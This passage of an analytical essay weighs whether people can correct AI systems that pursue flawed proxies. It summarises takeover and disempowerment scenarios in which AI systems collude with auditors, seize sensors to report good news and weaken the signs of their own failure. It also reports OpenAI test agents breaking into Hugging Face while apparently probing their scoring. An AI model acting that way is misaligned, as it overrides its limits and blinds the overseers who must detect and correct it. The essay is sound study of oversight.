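
The same model also supports the optimists. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the person review the situation at regular intervals and give the machine a new proxy. To choose one, she works out the sensitivity of each feature, which is how much value a little more of it adds for the resources it uses:

sensitivity of feature i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

where s is the amount of the feature, U the total value and C the use of resources. In the example this comes to 1/(2s). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and about 0.07 for well-being, so trading well-being for revenue is worthwhile. When all four features reach 5, every sensitivity is 0.1 and she should stop. If she always picks the most sensitive features and stops in time, the total value never falls.

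This guarantee assumes that the person sees the true state of the world at each review and can freely change the proxy. It also assumes that the world changes slowly compared with the time between reviews, and that the machine wastes nothing, so it lowers well-being only when that gains revenue. Without the last assumption, the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch the machine off immediately.

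Neth replies that someone who could measure every feature and its sensitivity would hardly need a proxy. He suggests a less demanding policy, "chill optimization", which is to use the best proxy available and stop when things in general start getting worse. This is one way to limit how hard a system pursues a flawed objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works that discuss such limits, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Neth's policy requires people to know only whether life is getting better or worse. He acknowledges that even this can be difficult, because harm may come late or have some other cause, such as a natural disaster.

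### The argument from corporations

Experience gives a second reason for optimism. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, takes a standard argument that AI will lead to catastrophe and replaces "AI" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals, those goals differ from what people in general want, and a large company can do far more than any individual. The reworded argument implies that corporations will destroy the world, but people and other organizations have kept the problems they cause more or less under control.

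Grace also doubts that an AI system trained on human examples would get human values badly wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that leaving one element out of a description of what people want, such as their dislike of boredom, could produce a future nobody would want. Grace answers that a face without a nose is badly wrong too, but image generators trained on photographs hardly ever make that mistake.

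Her answer is a good reply to the fear of one crude omission. It helps less with the question of whether errors would be corrected, because anyone can spot a missing nose, and drawing a face doesn't change the faces people compare it with. If a generator's pictures gradually changed what people thought a face should look like, their approval would be weaker evidence that it had learned the right thing.

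The comparison with corporations is harder to answer. Grace anticipates the reply that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, and says the argument about AI would then need to include this difference. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue that existing work already answers her objections or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. Grace considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but doesn't see why anyone would think it overwhelmingly likely.

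### How correction could stop

The pessimists' argument has four steps:

1. People correct a proxy only if they have some sign that it has failed.
2. The sign has to come from a source that the system does not control.
3. A system can weaken such signs by changing how people behave, what the records contain or what people want, until these match its model.
4. Correction can therefore stop while the gap between the proxy and its purpose keeps growing.

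The need for a sign of failure is hard to dispute, although people can also act on a prediction, as engineers do when they strengthen a bridge before it cracks. The demand that the sign be independent is slightly too strong, because spikes in the window tax's own records revealed the distortion, and the Oakland simulations suggest that police could partly correct their crime data using their own patrol records.

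There is good evidence, from simulations and a few real cases, that systems can weaken the signs of their own errors. A prediction can look accurate because people acted on it, and an assistant can leave someone content with a change she had asked it to prevent. But each of these affects only some of the evidence. In the radiotherapy example, people could still have found the harm by simply counting deaths before and after the new policy. To prevent all correction, a system would have to affect nearly every sign that people might use, or leave so few that nobody acts on them.

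A fading signal might delay correction or prevent it. Suppose people have a 20 per cent chance each year of discovering that a proxy has failed. They have an 89 per cent chance of discovering it within ten years and will almost certainly do so eventually. But if the system's growing influence halves the yearly chance each year, to 10 per cent, then 5 and so on, the chance that they *ever* find out is only about 35 per cent, with 28 percentage points of that coming in the first two years. These numbers are invented, but they show why the pessimists' conclusion depends on the system's influence continuing to grow. If the system weakened the signal only once, people would take longer to discover the failure but would still almost certainly do so.

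### Three accounts of how it might happen

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes two ways this could happen and rejects the stereotype of a malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise. In the first, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, but not what they can't. For example, it could help a police force reduce reported crime without preventing crime. For a time, people notice such problems and improve the measures. As the world becomes more complicated, they hand over that work too, to systems that also pursue something measurable. In the second, some systems acquire influence for its own sake and spread because they are good at it.

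In the discussion beneath *What failure looks like*, Christiano adds that video footage of the world might still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, because the problem would lie in facts too complicated for people to understand. Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubts that such a halfway state would last. He argues that if people still had fairly trustworthy AI systems, they would use them to build better ones and to undo damage from things like feeds that maximize clicks. If they had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose control of nearly everything. Christiano thought people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

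Shulman's objection is serious because it treats AI as part of how errors get corrected. Its strength depends on whether the AI systems that look for problems make the same mistakes as the systems they check. For example, an employer learns little by asking her screening model to review its own shortlist.

In a longer story from 2021, Christiano imagines an economy in which AI systems run factories, investments and armies that people can judge only by results. Early failures are easy to recognize. An automated adviser puts its client's money into a fraud, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report fake revenue. People respond by adding penalties, cameras and second auditors, and this works for years. Eventually machines build and maintain the cameras too, and people can no longer tell real warnings from false ones. In the end, the AI systems seize the sensors and make them report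 good news. Christiano offered the story as an informal sketch in which society handles AI more competently, and alignment proves harder, than he expected.

The ending is a case of conformity on paper, which an inspector could normally expose. But by then people depend on machines to do the inspecting, and can take a factory apart without working out what it is for. Christiano's talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* gives some reasons why people might lose track in this way. AI systems could be numerous and fast, with more experience of their field than any person. People might also automate the work of understanding a field well enough to deploy AI in it.

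In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, markets and cultures have served people partly because they needed them as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and customers. If AI systems can fill more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to people, and may then use their influence on one another to reduce people's role further. This could happen without false records or an AI system that seizes power.

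Grace asked for a stated difference between AI and corporations, and this is one. A company that mistreats everyone loses staff and customers, but an automated company selling to other automated companies might not. This also shows a gap in the four steps, which rely on people making a correction once they have a sign of failure. The cultivators of Bengal knew what had happened to them, and critics in Congress opposed the allotment of Native American land from the beginning, but neither group had the power to get the policy changed.

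These accounts support different parts of the argument. Christiano's 2019 essay is mostly about the growing gap between measures and their purposes, and how people lose the ability to repair the measures. His 2021 story gives the fullest description of how a system could come to control the signs of its own failure. Kulveit and colleagues explain how correction could stop even when those signs are plain. None of these accounts covers changes in what people want in much detail, and the evidence for such changes comes from research on recommender systems. The accounts are also scenarios, and a writer can make each step of a scenario plausible without showing that the whole sequence is likely.

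### Whether machine categories are easier to correct

States usually sorted people into a few categories and published the rules, because officials had to apply them by hand. In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023), Henry Farrell and Marion Fourcade compare this with machine learning, which also sorts people but adjusts its categories as they respond. They argue that machine learning replaces visible feedback loops with invisible ones, and presents outcomes it has shaped as people's own choices. Someone who thinks his feed simply reflects his taste has no reason to complain about it.

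The 2024 essay *Seeing Like a Data Structure* extends Scott's argument to software. It points out that officials once made society legible to themselves, whereas companies now leave this to programs whose categories even the people in charge may not understand. Tax offices and hospitals have long used rough categories with tolerable results, so the essay is too sweeping when it predicts failure on the grounds that reality is too messy for any system of rules. Correction depends on how easily someone can find and fix a bad category.

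Having many categories can help reveal errors. Suppose a bank sorts a million customers into 1,000 categories of 1,000 people, and a fault raises the share it wrongly refuses in one category from 5 to 7 per cent. The overall rate rises by 0.002 percentage points, which nobody would notice, so a journalist who had only that figure could not look for the fault. The bank could find it by looking at each category separately. Chance alone would make about three other categories look equally bad, but the bank could check the suspicious ones again with the next year's customers.

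Adjustable categories are quicker to correct. A French commune might use the same land map for a century, while a bank can replace a model overnight. But if the bank's software redraws its categories every month, nobody can recheck suspicious categories a year later unless the bank has kept the old versions. Frequent retraining can also remove a warning, as in the radiotherapy example.

Secrecy is the difference between AI and administrative measures that most hinders correction. Leopold Zunz could refute the Prussian ban on "Christian" first names because the rule was public. The people it affected also knew who else was affected and could act together. Someone whom a model puts in an unnamed category does not know who else is in it. Similarly, the window tax would have left no spikes in the tax records if each house had had its own secret threshold.

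People do find out some of what software rewards. According to *Seeing Like a Data Structure*, restaurants have named themselves "Thai Food Near Me" to please mapping apps, songwriters have moved the chorus closer to the beginning to suit Spotify, and podcasters have mispronounced words on purpose because listeners' corrections count as engagement. The essay treats these tricks as signs that the systems are breaking down, and such signs are useful. Anyone who walks past a restaurant with an odd name like that can tell it was written for a machine. It is harder to recognize subtler changes, such as a restaurant making a dish more photogenic at the expense of its taste.

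Machine categories have one large advantage over official ones because outsiders can test them if they get access. A researcher can give a model the same application a thousand times and change one detail each time. Nobody could have done that with a settlement officer in Bengal. Old bureaucracies were not always open either, and many of the people in their registers couldn't read them. If outsiders have access and past versions are stored, machine categories could be easier to correct than anything Scott describes. Otherwise, the number of categories and the speed of change mainly benefit whoever runs the system.

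### A faulty test and a break-in

An audit published in 2026 shows people discovering failures in practice. SWE-bench Verified was a leading test of how well AI models fix problems in real software. It contains 500 problems, and each solution is judged by running tests on it automatically. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after paying programmers to weed out faulty problems. On 23 February 2026 the company published an audit of the 138 problems that models most often failed, and said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4 per cent of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

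That makes at least 82 faulty problems out of 500. A model that solved every problem correctly could have lost up to 16 percentage points because of them and scored below a model that remembered the expected answers. In September, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed".

The optimists' account fits this case well. People could compare a rejected solution with the test and see that the test was wrong, and no model influenced that comparison. But the correction took 18 months, on a measure that the whole industry was watching. The audit also started from problems that models failed. Developers have a clear reason to investigate a fault that lowers their scores, and less reason to search the 362 problems they did not audit for tests that let bad code pass. Self-interest did not decide everything, though, because OpenAI also reported that models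 had seen some problems beforehand, which would have raised their scores.

The other event was more serious. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents whose cyberattack skills OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, also investigated and reported on 26 August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scoring them.

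OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it traced the attack to them, and afterwards paused some of its training for two weeks. So people noticed a failure and responded within weeks, much as the optimists would expect. But the first public warning came from the victim, Hugging Face, which had its own systems to examine and its own reasons to speak up, so its account did not depend on the company running the test. This supports the pessimists' premise that an independent source matters. Still, agents capable of a serious intrusion did not manage to hide it for long, though they may not have tried very hard, since they were apparently trying to learn about the scoring.

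### Whether people would report slower harms

Hugging Face was a single victim with skilled staff, and the harm took three days. Many harms are more spread out. If a faulty system costs one company £10 million, the company will pay investigators to find out why, but if it costs ten million people £1 each, hardly any of them will spend an hour on a complaint. People also can't report a harm unless they know it happened to them and have some idea of the cause. A widow driven from her fields knows both, but a job applicant screened out by a model knows only that she didn't get an interview.

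People can notice diffuse harm quickly if it starts suddenly. Users complained about the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, because millions of them got it at once and remembered the previous version. If the same change had arrived in small steps over five years, many would have had no clear memory of the original to compare it with, and newer users would never have used it. How quickly people notice a harm may therefore depend more on how suddenly it starts than on how many people it affects.

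Surveys and experiments can find slow effects that nobody reports. The experiment on X detected a shift in political opinions in only seven weeks, but the company had introduced algorithmic ranking seven years earlier. Researchers had the methods long before the experiment, but somebody had to decide to look, find the money and recruit users. To study an AI system that gives each person different answers, they would also have to know what to ask about. A study that began before a system's release could record how people lived and what they wanted before the system could influence them.

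We can't tell from the published incidents of 2026 what share of harms people notice, because the unnoticed ones aren't among them. Researchers could estimate the share much as biologists count fish in a lake, by having two groups look for incidents independently. Suppose one group finds 20 and the other 15, with 10 in common. The second group has found half of the first group's incidents, so it has probably found about half of all incidents, which would put the total near 30. Together the groups have found 25, so they have missed about five. But the estimate will be too low if some incidents are hard for both groups to find. Both groups would probably miss a harm that builds up over ten years among people who blame themselves or the economy for it.
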